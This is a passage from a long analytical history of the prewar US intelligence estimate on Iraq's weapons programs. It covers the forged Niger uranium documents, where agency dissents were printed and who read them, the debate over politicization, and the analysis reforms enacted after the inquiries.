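The agencies also failed to check the source of a claim about uranium. They wrote in the estimate that Iraq was trying to buy uranium ore and yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, and that a foreign intelligence service had reported that Niger planned to send several tons. They relied mainly on three reports the service gave the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. One included the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons.

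The agreement was a forgery, but the claim carried little weight in the estimate. Most agencies based their conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program mainly on the aluminum tubes, and did not rely on the Niger reports. Only DOE did, and it also relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment. INR called the reports "highly dubious".

The agencies could not have examined the documents while writing the estimate, because an Italian journalist gave them to the US embassy in Rome on October 9, more than a week after the estimate was finished. They had less excuse for what they did afterward. INR warned the other agencies that month that the documents might not be authentic, but WINPAC did not obtain copies until several months later. In January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence besides the tubes there was for a nuclear program. WINPAC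 cited the uranium and did not mention INR's doubts. Later that month the President told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa.

The IAEA recognized the papers as forgeries as soon as it received them. They had false signatures and wrong official titles, and one gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday, July 7, 2000, which was a Friday. The CIA then found the same errors in the "verbatim text" it had received a year earlier, so its original reports and the documents that seemed to support them came from the same forgery. In April 2003 the agency withdrew two of the three reports and reissued the third with a warning.

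A little separate evidence suggested that Iraq might have been interested in buying uranium. Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador whom the CIA sent to Niger in February 2002, spoke to a former prime minister who knew of no uranium contract with Iraq but recalled that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss trade in 1999. The former prime minister guessed that the Iraqis meant uranium, and he let the subject drop. In June 2003 the CIA told Tenet that it no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had tried to buy uranium abroad.

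While Powell was preparing his UN speech at CIA headquarters, someone told him that there were doubts about the Niger reports, and he left out the claim about African uranium. The mobile plants were more important to his argument and would have been harder to give up, but nobody warned him about Curveball.

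## Where the dissents were printed and who saw them

The CIA officers who doubted Curveball never formally dissented. In the estimate itself, however, INR and DOE disputed parts of the nuclear judgment, and Air Force intelligence disputed the purpose of the drones. Critics often complain that the agencies buried such doubts in footnotes.

The complaint about footnotes concerns only whether readers could find the dissents. Readers who notice a dissent may still believe the majority, and drafters can print a dissent without changing the conclusion it disputes or how confidently they state it.

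### Where each dissent stood

INR's dissent was the easiest to find. In the text reprinted by the Australian Parliament, the first paragraph of the Key Judgments ends with a pointer to INR's "alternative view", so even a reader who stopped there would have learned that one agency disagreed about something. The dissent itself runs to about 300 words under its own heading at the end of the Key Judgments.

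INR accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" to maintain and acquire related capabilities. But it did not think the evidence made "a compelling case" for a comprehensive program, and it refused to predict when Iraq could have a weapon. It deferred to DOE's technical experts on the tubes, which it thought were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. Its own reasons for thinking so were the very large quantities, the way Iraq had tested the tubes, and the lack of secrecy.

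INR allowed that Iraq "may be" pursuing a full program, but it rightly objected that the evidence was weak. The Iraq Survey Group later found no attempt to rebuild the program, although many of Iraq's former enrichment specialists had jobs that could preserve their skills.

The other dissents were shorter, but they stood beside the claims they disputed.

| Dissent | Where it appears | Reason given there |
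|---|---|---|
| INR on the nuclear program and the tubes | Flagged in the first paragraph; set out at the end of the Key Judgments | Inadequate evidence; tubes poorly suited to centrifuges |
| DOE on the tubes | One sentence in parentheses, after the claim that the tubes and other purchases are "compelling evidence" | None |
| Air Force on the drones | A separate bullet in the Key Judgments, under the claims about drones | The new drone's small size suggests reconnaissance |
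| INR on African uranium | An annex on page 84 | None in the released excerpt |

Only the last of these dissents was hard to find. The agencies set out the claim about African uranium on page 24, and the released passage does not mention INR's doubts. INR called the claim "highly dubious" 60 pages later, at the end of an annex passage about aluminum tubes. The list of confidence levels referred readers to INR's view on page 84, but only in an entry about when Iraq would have a nuclear weapon. But the drafters had left African uranium out of the Key Judgments, so someone who read only the summary missed both the claim and the objection.

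The complaint that dissents were hidden in footnotes is therefore wrong about the three main ones. An important problem, the weak reasoning behind the figure of 500 tons of chemical agents, was hidden in a footnote, but no agency had dissented from that figure.

### What nobody dissented from

In the Key Judgments, no agency dissented from the claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was producing four chemical agents, and had mobile plants for making biological ones. The agencies also recorded no objection there to the judgments that "chances are even" that smallpox was part of Iraq's program and that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents.

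Some analysts had reservations, for example about the size of the chemical stockpile, but did not think them worth a formal dissent. A dissent commits a whole agency, so analysts are likely to save it for major disagreements. When a judgment has no printed dissent, a reader cannot tell whether everyone firmly believed it or some analysts had doubts they did not formally record.

The printed dissents may have made the other judgments look stronger. A careful reader who saw agencies disagree about tubes and drones could reasonably have assumed that they would also have disagreed about chemical and biological weapons if that evidence had been weak.

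### The Department of Energy's split position

DOE agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program but rejected the main evidence for this. According to the WMD Commission, DOE relied instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to reassemble its nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and the reports about African uranium.

This was consistent, since an agency can reject one argument for a conclusion and accept another. DOE reasoned that a secret attempt to buy uranium would be a significant sign of a nuclear program. But the uranium reports were unconfirmed, and none of the other agencies gave them much weight. The rest of the evidence was thin and partly wrong. The agencies wrote in the estimate that many workers at a planned magnet plant came from Iraq's old centrifuge program, but those workers had worked on a different enrichment method.

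The commission called DOE's position "flawed". The official in charge of drafting said he had questioned DOE about its logic at the coordination meeting and still had not fully understood it. A former senior intelligence officer thought the position "made sense politically but not substantively". DOE's own analyst at the meetings denied that anyone had put political pressure on the department, but conceded that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting."

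This remark suggests that DOE was reluctant to disagree with the majority on the larger question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. But it is one person's recollection after the failure, and it does not prove that DOE disbelieved its own conclusion. Because DOE agreed with the majority, INR was the only agency to dissent on that question.

A reader who trusted DOE about the tubes and the other agencies about the uranium would have been left with the magnets, machines, scientists and some construction as evidence. INR had looked at much the same evidence and found it inadequate. Counting the agencies that agreed on the conclusion hid their disagreement about the reasons for it.

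### What "most agencies" counted

The nuclear passages of the Key Judgments repeatedly refer to "most agencies" but never list them. The commission's account names them. The CIA and the DIA led the argument that the tubes were for centrifuges. At the coordination meeting, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the satellite-imagery agency NGA agreed with them. DOE and INR disagreed, making the count four to two on the tubes. On whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, the count was five to one.

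The commission describes DOE as the government's main source of nuclear expertise. The CIA had centrifuge specialists too, so the majority also included experts. But agencies that specialize in intercepts and satellite images had no obvious advantage in judging a centrifuge rotor, and each counted as much as DOE in determining what "most" agencies believed.

A simple calculation shows why the count was a poor guide. Suppose that before hearing from any agency a reader thinks centrifuges and rockets equally likely. Suppose also that each of the four majority agencies is right about such questions 60% of the time and DOE is right 80% of the time. Leave out INR, which took its technical view largely from DOE. These numbers are illustrative. If the agencies reached their views independently, the odds in favor of centrifuges are:

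(0.6 ÷ 0.4)^4 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 5.06 ÷ 4 = 1.27

This is a probability of about 56%. If the other three had just followed the CIA, the four votes would count as one, and the odds would be 1.5 ÷ 4, or a probability of about 27%. If the CIA's specialists were as good as DOE's and the other three followed them, the probability would be 50%. A reader who knew only that most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges would then have learned nothing about whether they were.

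The dissents also had little visible effect on the stated confidence. The entry under "high confidence" that covers Iraq's nuclear program does not refer to INR's view, and the majority called the evidence "compelling" immediately before the sentence reporting DOE's objection. An analyst who took DOE seriously would have had to ask how likely the program was if DOE was right. Suppose the majority thought it 95% likely that Iraq was rebuilding if the tubes were for centrifuges, and 40% likely if they were for rockets. If they gave DOE a 40% chance of being right, the overall probability would be:

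0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73

An analyst could still have written "probably" at 73%, but "compelling evidence" would have been hard to justify.

After the estimate, the CIA continued to tell senior officials that other agencies disagreed about the tubes. In a memorandum about Iraq's supposed cover story, it suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the disagreement. The CIA was using the dissent to help discount evidence that supported the dissenters. But Iraq had declared the rocket and its aluminum to inspectors in 1996, five years before American analysts began arguing about the tubes.

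The CIA left out the dissents at least once. *Analysis of Iraq's Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Disclosure* describes two assessments of Iraq's declaration to the UN, which came after the estimate. Their titles presented them as "U.S. analysis", and they criticized Iraq for failing to explain the tubes and the uranium from Niger. Neither mentioned that INR and DOE had dissented on what the tubes were for.

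### What the public was given

The public could not read any of the dissents in the classified estimate before the war. The CIA published a white paper based on the estimate, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), on October 4 of that year (the date given by Britain's Iraq Inquiry). The table compares the Key Judgments in the two documents.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper | Change |
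|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them; pointer to INR | "Iraq has continued" them | "We judge" and the pointer are gone |
| Gaps in knowledge | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" | The admission of ignorance is gone |
| Nuclear rebuilding | "in the view of most agencies" | "most analysts assess" | No sign that a whole agency disagreed |
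| Whether Iraq has a nuclear weapon | "we assess" that it does not yet | It "probably does not yet" | "Probably" added to a reassuring judgment |
| First weapon, without foreign material | Probably 2007 to 2009; 2005 to 2007 "much less likely" | Probably not until "the last half of the decade" | The likely and less likely dates are merged |
| Aluminum tubes | DOE thinks they are probably not for the nuclear program; INR agrees | "some believe" they are probably for conventional weapons | The disagreement remains, without names |
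| Chemical production | "We assess" that Iraq has resumed it; four agents named | Iraq has resumed it, "probably including" the four | "We assess" is gone; "probably" added for the agents |
| Chemical stockpile | "little specific information"; probably at least 100 tons, possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" | The admission and the range are gone |
| Biological agents | "We judge Iraq has some" | "Iraq has some", with possible use "against the US Homeland" | "We judge" is gone; a target is added |
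| Drones | One is "probably intended" for biological agents; Air Force disagrees | "most analysts believe" this | A qualifier is added; the Air Force's name and reason are gone |

The CIA could have dropped "we judge" for style, since readers of a public paper might not know who "we" were, but style does not explain why it removed the statement that the agencies had little specific information about the chemical stockpile. The white paper's longer discussion restores the range of 100 to 500 tons but still omits that statement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the Senate committee cited the stockpile passage and criticized the white paper most sharply for its systematic changes rather than hasty ones.

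The white paper's discussion includes a version of the more general admission, that because of Iraq's concealment, specific information on many aspects of the programs "is yet to be uncovered". The agencies had said in the classified text that they lacked information, but the CIA implied in the white paper that the information existed and Iraq was hiding it.

The white paper did not name DOE, the Air Force or INR as dissenters and left out most of their arguments, but it reported the disagreement about the tubes with the words "some believe". The CIA also worded the main sentence on the drones more cautiously in the white paper than in the classified estimate. The National Security Archive (2006), which wrote that the CIA left out "most of the dissents and caveats", is therefore more accurate than the Carnegie Endowment, which wrote that the white paper contained no reference to the three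 agencies' dissents.

The missing names still mattered, because someone who read that "some" specialists doubted the nuclear explanation could imagine a few stubborn individuals. Readers would probably have taken the doubters more seriously if they had known that they included the department that runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Shortly before the estimate, the CIA had also written in a classified paper on the tubes that "some" in the intelligence agencies thought conventional weapons more likely.

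Not every change made Iraq look more dangerous. The CIA left the claims about smallpox and genetically engineered agents out of the white paper's Key Judgments, and the paper's section on nuclear weapons does not mention African uranium. But the Key Judgments also omit the passage on Saddam Hussein's intentions, including the judgment that Iraq "for now" appeared to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. Some of the white paper's overconfidence came directly from the classified text, which also has a sentence that begins "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons."

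### What the President read

President Bush also received a one-page version, the President's Summary, which the White House refused to declassify or give to the congressional committees. The WMD Commission, which saw all the documents, quotes INR as judging in the summary that the evidence "indicates, at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort." This dissent is stronger than the one in the Key Judgments, where INR said Iraq was making "at least" a limited effort to maintain and acquire nuclear-related capabilities.

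The summary also covered the tubes, according to *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006). Waas, a journalist who cited records and unnamed officials, quotes its statement that most agencies linked the tubes to uranium enrichment, but that "INR and DOE believe" conventional weapons were the more likely use. Several senior officials told Waas that Tenet handed Bush the page in early October 2002 and that Bush read it in Tenet's presence.

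The commission's quotation shows that INR's dissent on the nuclear program was on the page. The evidence that the page also included the tubes dissent, and that Bush read it, comes from sources outsiders cannot check. But it fits what the CIA was telling other senior officials. The New York Times reported, also citing unnamed officials, that Condoleezza Rice's staff had learned of DOE's doubts almost a year before she said on television that the tubes were suited only to nuclear programs.

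On October 7, Bush said in a speech that Iraq had tried to buy tubes and other equipment "needed for gas centrifuges", without mentioning that anyone disagreed. By Waas's account, he had received the summary within the previous week. In July 2003 Rice told reporters that if there had been doubts about the intelligence underlying the estimate, nobody had communicated them to the President, the Vice President or her. Perhaps she distinguished doubts about the intelligence from disagreement over what it meant. If Waas is right, though, Bush had at least seen that two agencies rejected the nuclear explanation. Waas also reports that in January 2003 Rice and Vice President Dick Cheney received a memorandum describing the disagreement.

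If these accounts are accurate, the dissent reached the President in a form he could take in within a minute. Nobody outside the White House knows how much weight he gave it. He could reasonably have sided with most of his agencies and still told the public that they were divided. Powell did mention the disagreement about the tubes in his UN speech.

### How many legislators read it

Every member of Congress could read the full classified estimate, as could aides with security clearances. The Senate approved the use of force by 77 votes to 23 on October 11, 2002. PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* recounts that Barack Obama, who was not a senator at the time of the vote, later argued that senators should have read the estimate because the chairman of the Intelligence Committee had urged them to.

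The number of senators who read the estimate is uncertain. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that only six had, citing logs that readers had to sign. In a survey of senators who had voted, reported in The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 said they had read it in full. Another 38 had not or could not recall, and the rest declined to comment or did not reply. A spokeswoman for the committee's chairman told The Hill that no record existed of who had read it, while a former senior congressional intelligence aide was certain that the number was below ten.

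The survey's count of 22 senators may well be too high, because the survey came years after the vote, when it was embarrassing to admit not having read the estimate. John Edwards, a member of the Intelligence Committee, first said he had read it and then took this back. The count of six depends on logs that the committee says do not exist. Twenty-two senators is about a fifth of the Senate, and some of those who did not answer the survey may also have read the whole document. But if the former aide is right, fewer than ten senators read it all.

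INR, DOE and the Air Force all had their main objections in the Key Judgments, so a senator who read only that classified summary could still have found them. John Kerry said he had read the summary and relied on briefings for the rest. Senators who skipped the body of the estimate missed INR's remark about African uranium and the footnote on the chemical stockpile.

Senators who read the whole estimate also reached different conclusions. Patrick Leahy said its findings were enough to make him vote against the war. Pat Roberts read it and thought Iraq had the weapons. Joseph Biden said he had read it, and he voted to authorize force.

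### Whether readers had only to look

Defenders could fairly argue that the agencies had done what an estimate requires. Tenet wrote in *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (August 2003) that "we encourage dissent and reflect it in alternative views." Stuart Cohen of the National Intelligence Council still maintained in CIA's *Iraq's WMD Programs* (2003) that the agencies had been on "solid ground" in reaching their judgments. Cohen was wrong, but Tenet had a point about the dissents. The estimate's opening paragraph flagged INR's disagreement, and INR's explanation was short and in plain English, so officials and legislators with access who overlooked the dissent cannot blame the layout.

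A busy reader might still have missed the dissent. The WMD Commission mentions a general criticism that NIEs are too long, read poorly and are unpopular with their intended readers. But a reader put off by the full estimate had reason to read the summary, which included the main dissents. On whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, it is largely true that anyone with a security clearance only had to look to find the dissent.

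The public had no such opportunity, because the white paper did not name the dissenting agencies. Even a senator who read the whole classified estimate would have found no dissent on whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, because no agency had written one.

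## Would written assumptions have changed the estimate?

No agency dissented on chemical and biological weapons because every agency took it for granted that Iraq had kept some. An obvious remedy is to make analysts write such assumptions down so that somebody can question them. The case that this would have helped in October 2002 has four premises:

1. The agencies did not state the assumptions behind the estimate.
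2. If they had stated them, somebody would have challenged them.
3. A challenge would have changed the conclusions, or at least lowered the agencies' confidence in them.
4. Lower confidence would have mattered to the people who used the estimate.

If only the first three are true, the agencies would have written a better estimate, but the United States would still have gone to war.

### What the agencies did not write down

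The agencies did admit that they knew little. Kerr and colleagues found that many of the prewar papers had appropriate caveats, but none of them questioned the basic assumptions. Readers could see from the caveats that evidence was missing, but the analysts never wrote that they had filled the gaps largely with assumptions based on what Iraq had done before 1998.

The most important assumption concerned Saddam Hussein's motives. Robert Jervis, a Columbia University political scientist who led a small team that studied the failure, thinks analysts were at least partly aware of this assumption but never defended it, because it seemed obviously true and almost everyone agreed (*Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis, 2010). They assumed that only banned programs could explain Iraq's refusal to cooperate with inspectors, and that Iraq's policy had not changed. Saddam now appears to have realized in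 the 1990s that he could not build up large programs under sanctions and inspections.

The CIA reached a similar conclusion in *Misreading Intentions*, its 2006 review. In a passage quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), the agency says that analysts "did not spend adequate time examining the premise" that Iraq had changed its behavior, and did not properly consider that what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was mostly accurate. In another passage, quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, the agency says that analysts concentrated on looking for weapons and thought less about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would most want to protect.

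An assumptions log could have included the entry "Iraq obstructs inspectors because it has weapons to hide", with a space for other explanations. Anyone filling in that space would have had a good chance of noticing, as Jervis does, that Saddam Hussein's behavior in the 18 months before the war made little sense whether or not he had weapons, because it made his overthrow almost certain.

### Choosing which assumption to question

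That entry is easy to write now. In 2002 a complete log would also have listed assumptions about tanker trucks, rocket tolerances, missing chemicals and the honesty of defectors, and nobody had identified the one that mattered most. Jervis points out that strong assumptions also led analysts to many correct conclusions about Iraq, and that they could not have re-examined everything all the time.

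*Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (Jervis, 2006), a review of the official inquiries, criticizes their "excessive hindsight". The WMD Commission itself called hindsight "an occupational hazard" of such bodies. Someone who knows the outcome will find the warnings easy to spot and may judge the reasoning by the result. Jervis gives an example of a decision that turned out well despite faulty estimates. In June 1940, Winston Churchill persuaded his colleagues to keep fighting Germany, using estimates of German strength that were even more faulty than the Iraq estimate.

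Jervis suggests concentrating on assumptions that nobody disputes in ordinary work, that the conclusions depend on, and that analysts can investigate. The assumption about Saddam Hussein's motives meets these conditions even without hindsight. Nobody was disputing it in September 2002, the judgments on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons all depended on it, and analysts could have studied what, other than weapons, a frightened dictator might want to hide from foreign inspectors. The assumption that the aluminum tubes were wrong for rockets would not have qualified, because the Department of Energy was already disputing it.

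### Whether anyone would have objected

The Senate Intelligence Committee faulted managers who did not press analysts to question their assumptions. It also concluded that groupthink had made CIA analysts incapable of considering that Iraq might have dismantled its programs, according to *What other inquiries found*, the Los Angeles Times' summary of the investigations. Kerr and colleagues found that the layers of management review had failed to identify the key problems.

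Jervis calls the diagnosis of groupthink "simply incorrect" if the committee meant it literally. Psychologists use the term for small, close-knit groups whose members avoid disagreement because agreement is comfortable. People working in relative isolation did much of the work on Iraq, and many of the groups involved were large and kept changing. He concedes that the committee used the word loosely to mean a general pressure to conform, and that there is much truth in this looser claim. But the agencies disagreed sharply over the tubes and the drones. People may also agree because they have good reasons to, and Jervis suspects that analysts agree just as much when they turn out to be right.

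The disagreement affects how much a log of assumptions could have helped. If analysts were protecting group harmony, the same group would have written and approved the log. If they were working apart and borrowing each other's conclusions, a log would have been more useful, because they would have received the assumptions along with the conclusions. The evidence from Iraq fits the second description better. Chemical weapons analysts became more confident because of the judgments about biological weapons, and the CIA's centrifuge analysts relied on Army rocket specialists who had not looked up Iraq's rocket. In both cases, a reader of the log could have seen how little support the borrowed judgment had.

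The WMD Commission blamed thin collection and poor tradecraft, the methods of gathering, checking and analyzing intelligence. A log of assumptions could have improved the methods but could not have supplied the missing information. The commission thought that doubts would have lingered even if the agencies had recruited one of Saddam Hussein's few confidants. Its harshest criticism was that analysts had not even considered that he might have ended his programs. Jervis notes that nobody wrote a paper setting out competing explanations of Iraq's behavior, and no "red team" attacked the prevailing view.

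The agencies had already put many doubts in writing, with little effect. Kerr and colleagues found that the growing need for caveats did not lead to any internal review. Israeli intelligence used a red team on Iraq, but the team's colleagues found its arguments unpersuasive. People outside the agencies could discuss Saddam Hussein's motives without secret information, yet even opponents of the war offered no account close to the truth. Jacques Chirac, the French president, was one of the few doubters, and remarked that intelligence services "intoxicate each other".

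INR challenged the nuclear judgment without a log of assumptions. Jervis cites a journalist's argument that INR, unlike the CIA, had developed a culture that encouraged dissent. If that is right, a log would have helped most in an office where people already felt free to object.

### How far a challenge would have moved the judgment

Kerr and colleagues thought analysts might have been more inclined to examine their assumptions if policymakers had been less interested in Iraq, but that doing so was unlikely to have changed judgments that were "longstanding and firmly held." Jervis thinks the agencies should have considered alternatives, but agrees that this probably would not have changed the estimates. He adds that the account people now believe did not clearly fit the evidence of 2002 any better than the wrong one did. According to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review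 of his book, Jervis thinks the failure lay in the analysts' certainty, since their wrong reading was very plausible.

Nobody can test these expert opinions, because they are about something that did not happen, but a calculation can show what they depend on. Suppose that Iraq was 90% likely to obstruct inspectors if it had weapons. How much the obstruction should raise the probability of weapons then depends on how likely Iraq was to obstruct inspectors if it had none. Keeping a log would have led analysts to ask this. In the table, the starting probability covers all the other evidence, such as Iraq's history and its missing stocks. The numbers are illustrative.

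| Chance that Iraq obstructs inspectors without having weapons | Probability of weapons, starting from 50% | Probability of weapons, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 97% |
| 40% | 69% | 90% |
| 70% | 56% | 84% |

If an analyst starts at 80% and decides that Iraq would probably have obstructed inspectors even without weapons, the final estimate falls from 97% to 84%. That still supports the conclusion, but "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" should become "Baghdad probably has" them. If the analyst starts at 50%, the estimate falls from 90% to 56%, and the analyst should say that the agencies do not know. Jervis in effect argues that the other evidence justified a high starting point. He is probably right about chemical and biological weapons, given what Iraq had hidden before 1995.

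The nuclear judgment was easier to overturn, because the CIA could have checked its main assumption about the tubes, and INR's dissent shows that a different conclusion was possible. An honest log of assumptions could therefore have changed what the agencies concluded about Iraq's nuclear program, but on chemical and biological weapons it would more likely have changed how firmly they stated their conclusions.

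### Whether policy drove the intelligence

All of this assumes that the analysts made honest mistakes. If they wrote what the White House wanted to read, they would have written down assumptions that supported it.

The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure. Every analyst it asked denied that pressure had altered a judgment, and the commission wrote to the President that intelligence professionals had told him what they believed and "were simply wrong." Senate investigators also found no one who admitted yielding to pressure. Richard Kerr told them that some people always feel pushed in such situations. When the interviewer replied that the staff could not find any of them, Kerr suggested that those people might know better than to talk to the investigators.

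Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments on Iraq from 2000 to 2005, thinks the investigators asked the wrong question. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, the transcript of a 2006 public discussion, he says that they basically asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and that the analysts unsurprisingly said no. In his view, pressure works less directly. Policymakers' questions determine what analysts spend their time on, and managers approve welcome drafts more easily than unwelcome ones. Pillar notes that the commission reported this uneven treatment of drafts but did not ask the managers why. According to an article quoted in War Is Crime's *Ex-CIA Official Faults Use of Data on Iraq*, he compares the pressure to "a strong wind consistently blowing in one direction", which people may bend to without knowing it.

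Three Democrats on the Senate committee, John Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, attached additional views to its 2004 report. They objected that the report did not fully explain the intense pressure the agencies were under when they made their judgments.

The political scientist Joshua Rovner distinguishes direct politicization, such as bullying analysts, from indirect politicization, in which policymakers signal which answers they want, in FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), a summary of the argument of his book *Fixing the Facts*. He argues that analysts in Washington and London were candid about their ignorance until mid-2002, when policymakers who needed public support for confronting Iraq began asking the same questions repeatedly, and the assessments became more alarming and less qualified. On August 1, two months before the estimate, the CIA gave senior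 officials a paper that confidently linked the tubes to uranium enrichment.

Rovner's timing fits the growing certainty of the language better than it fits the origins of the main errors. In 2001, CIA analysts were already arguing that the tubes were for centrifuges, and Curveball's reports began in 2000. The larger figure for the chemical stockpile also followed new information from the truck photographs, though Rovner is right that the 500-ton upper limit did not come from them.

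Jervis says he began his research believing that pressure explained the failure and changed his mind. He set out his reasons in a 2010 exchange of letters with the writer Thomas Powers in The New York Review of Books:

| Jervis's argument | What can be said against it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war reached similar conclusions | Powers denies that Russia, France, Canada and Germany shared the American view, and points to Germany's warnings about Curveball |
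| State Department and other analysts whose agencies were most exposed to pressure dissented | Powers replies that only the CIA's conclusion mattered |
| Most of the conclusions predate the pressure | Powers thinks the late pressure is what counts, because it shaped the final text |
| The CIA refused to affirm an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, despite heavy pressure | Analysts already disagreed with the White House about al-Qaeda, but they agreed with it about weapons |

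The al-Qaeda comparison is Jervis's best evidence that analysts could resist pressure. But analysts who resisted pressure to say something they thought false could still have been influenced by encouragement to say something they already believed. Kerr and colleagues, who also contrast the two cases, suggest that any pressure on the weapons judgments may have been "reinforcing". Powers infers the motive from how large and convenient the error was. He treats it as a rule that the CIA does what the president wants, which makes it hard for him to explain why the agency resisted on al-Qaeda.

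The less extreme accounts disagree less than the quarrel suggests. Pillar suspects that without politicization there would have been no "fundamental differences" in the weapons judgments, only differences in wording, caveats and emphasis. His view carries some weight because he is a critic of the administration and had reason to blame it for his colleagues' errors. Jervis grants that the political climate discouraged critical analysis and encouraged excessive certainty, and that analysts knew they would be criticized if they suggested that Iraq's capabilities were limited. On this reading, the belief in hidden weapons came from the analysts, and the political climate helped remove the doubts. A log of assumptions would have been meant to preserve those doubts, so the analysts keeping it would have faced the same discouragement.

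### When the inspectors returned

A log of assumptions might have helped most after October, when UN inspectors began reporting again. If the agencies had recorded in the estimate what would count against each assumption, they could have compared the inspectors' findings with those criteria. For mobile plants or chemical stocks, the entry could have specified how many searches of suspect sites would have to fail before the agencies lowered their confidence. Setting that number before the results came in would have made failed searches harder to explain away.

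The CIA did not revise its judgments, and scholars disagree about why. Rovner blames the publicity, because once the CIA had made its conclusions public, it could not revise them without admitting that it had been wrong. He adds that would-be dissenters found no support. By his account, Iraq's foreign minister reported through intermediaries that there were no mobile biological plants, and the CIA's European division chief tried for months to pursue the lead but could not interest his superiors. Jervis sees "politicization late in the day", in which analysts realized war was coming and did not stand in its way. A commitment made in advance would have been embarrassing to ignore, so it could have helped if the cause was pride in a published judgment. It would have helped much less if everyone had concluded that the evidence no longer mattered.

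### What less certainty would have meant to readers

Britain's Butler Review, an inquiry by senior political figures, published its findings in July 2004. Jervis reports that it found readers of British intelligence thought "likely" and "probable" conveyed slightly different degrees of certainty, but the people writing the assessments used the words interchangeably. Some of the care in qualifying a judgment is lost if writers and readers don't agree on what the qualifiers mean.

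The Butler Review also examined the claim, made famous by the British government's public dossier, that Iraq could use chemical weapons within 45 minutes of a decision. The claim referred to short-range battlefield weapons, but Tony Blair, the prime minister, left the impression that they threatened the whole region. The review concluded that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's joint assessments, should not have included the claim without saying what it was believed to refer to. Without that explanation, readers could make their own assumptions about which weapons were meant. One of the review's main recommendations was that the committee should not publish assessments at all.

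Officials in Washington received much of their intelligence in conversation. Kerr and colleagues thought that briefings, which lacked the formal caveats of written papers, probably made the conclusions sound more certain than the facts allowed. While the analysts were writing the estimate, apparent confirmation also arrived from a very well-placed source. It was so sensitive that the analysts did not see it, and they could not have recorded an assumption about a source they didn't know existed. According to Jervis, this confirmation made the officials in charge of the estimate and top policymakers more confident.

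A more cautious estimate probably would not have changed the President's mind. In an article quoted in Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006), Pillar wrote that the flawed weapons intelligence did not lead to the war. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on a political science blog, notes that neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice read the whole estimate at the time and that the public campaign for war began before the agencies wrote it. Kerr and colleagues say that NIEs have seldom had much influence on policy decisions, but they think policymakers deferred to the agencies on weapons, unlike on postwar Iraq, because the subject seemed to require secret information and technical skill. If the agencies had been less sure, Bush might still have wanted the war, but he would have had less to justify it with.

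Officials could also have ignored the caveats in public. Announcing the last reports of the Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation in 2008, Rockefeller said that the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or nonexistent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. Jervis infers from such exaggeration that officials had to go beyond the intelligence because the agencies had not given them everything they wanted to say. A more cautious estimate would have widened the gap between the public claims and the intelligence, and members of Congress with access to the classified text could have pointed it out.

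Lower confidence had the best chance of making a difference in Congress. Powers argues that the administration needed an estimate frightening enough to get authorization for war, and that the CIA's claim of "high confidence" helped to provide it. Senators who wanted to wait for the inspectors would have had a better argument if the agencies had written that, judging mainly by its history, Iraq probably had chemical and biological weapons, and that they could not tell whether it was rebuilding its nuclear program. But at least 28 of the 77 senators who voted for the use of force would have had to change sides to defeat it.

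## The rules written after the inquiries and the evidence on whether they work

US intelligence analysts now have written instructions to state their most important assumptions, which the drafters of the Iraq estimate did not do. Congress laid the basis for these instructions in December 2004, and the main ones date from 2007. The agencies have done little to test whether the instructions make assessments more accurate.

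### An act that came before the Commission's report

The Senate Intelligence Committee published its first report on Iraq in July 2004, and President Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on December 17. The WMD Commission reported in March 2005, so its findings could influence only the later rules. Much of the Act responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001. It created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the intelligence agencies, a job that had belonged to the head of the CIA, and an Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to support the new director.

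The Act's provisions on analysis closely follow the Senate's criticisms. The director must have a process for ensuring that the agencies, "as appropriate", conduct alternative (or red-team) analysis, which challenges the prevailing conclusion. The director must also make a person or office responsible for analytic integrity. The Act, as quoted by ODNI, requires finished reports to be "timely, objective, independent of political considerations" and based on all available intelligence. Reviewers check whether analysts have described their sources properly, expressed their uncertainty, separated intelligence from assumptions and judgments, and considered alternatives. Analysts who think a report is biased or politicized can complain to an official in ODNI.

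The words "as appropriate" let the agencies decide when a conclusion needs a challenge. An agency is least likely to see the need when it considers a question settled, as every agency did with Iraq's chemical weapons in 2002.

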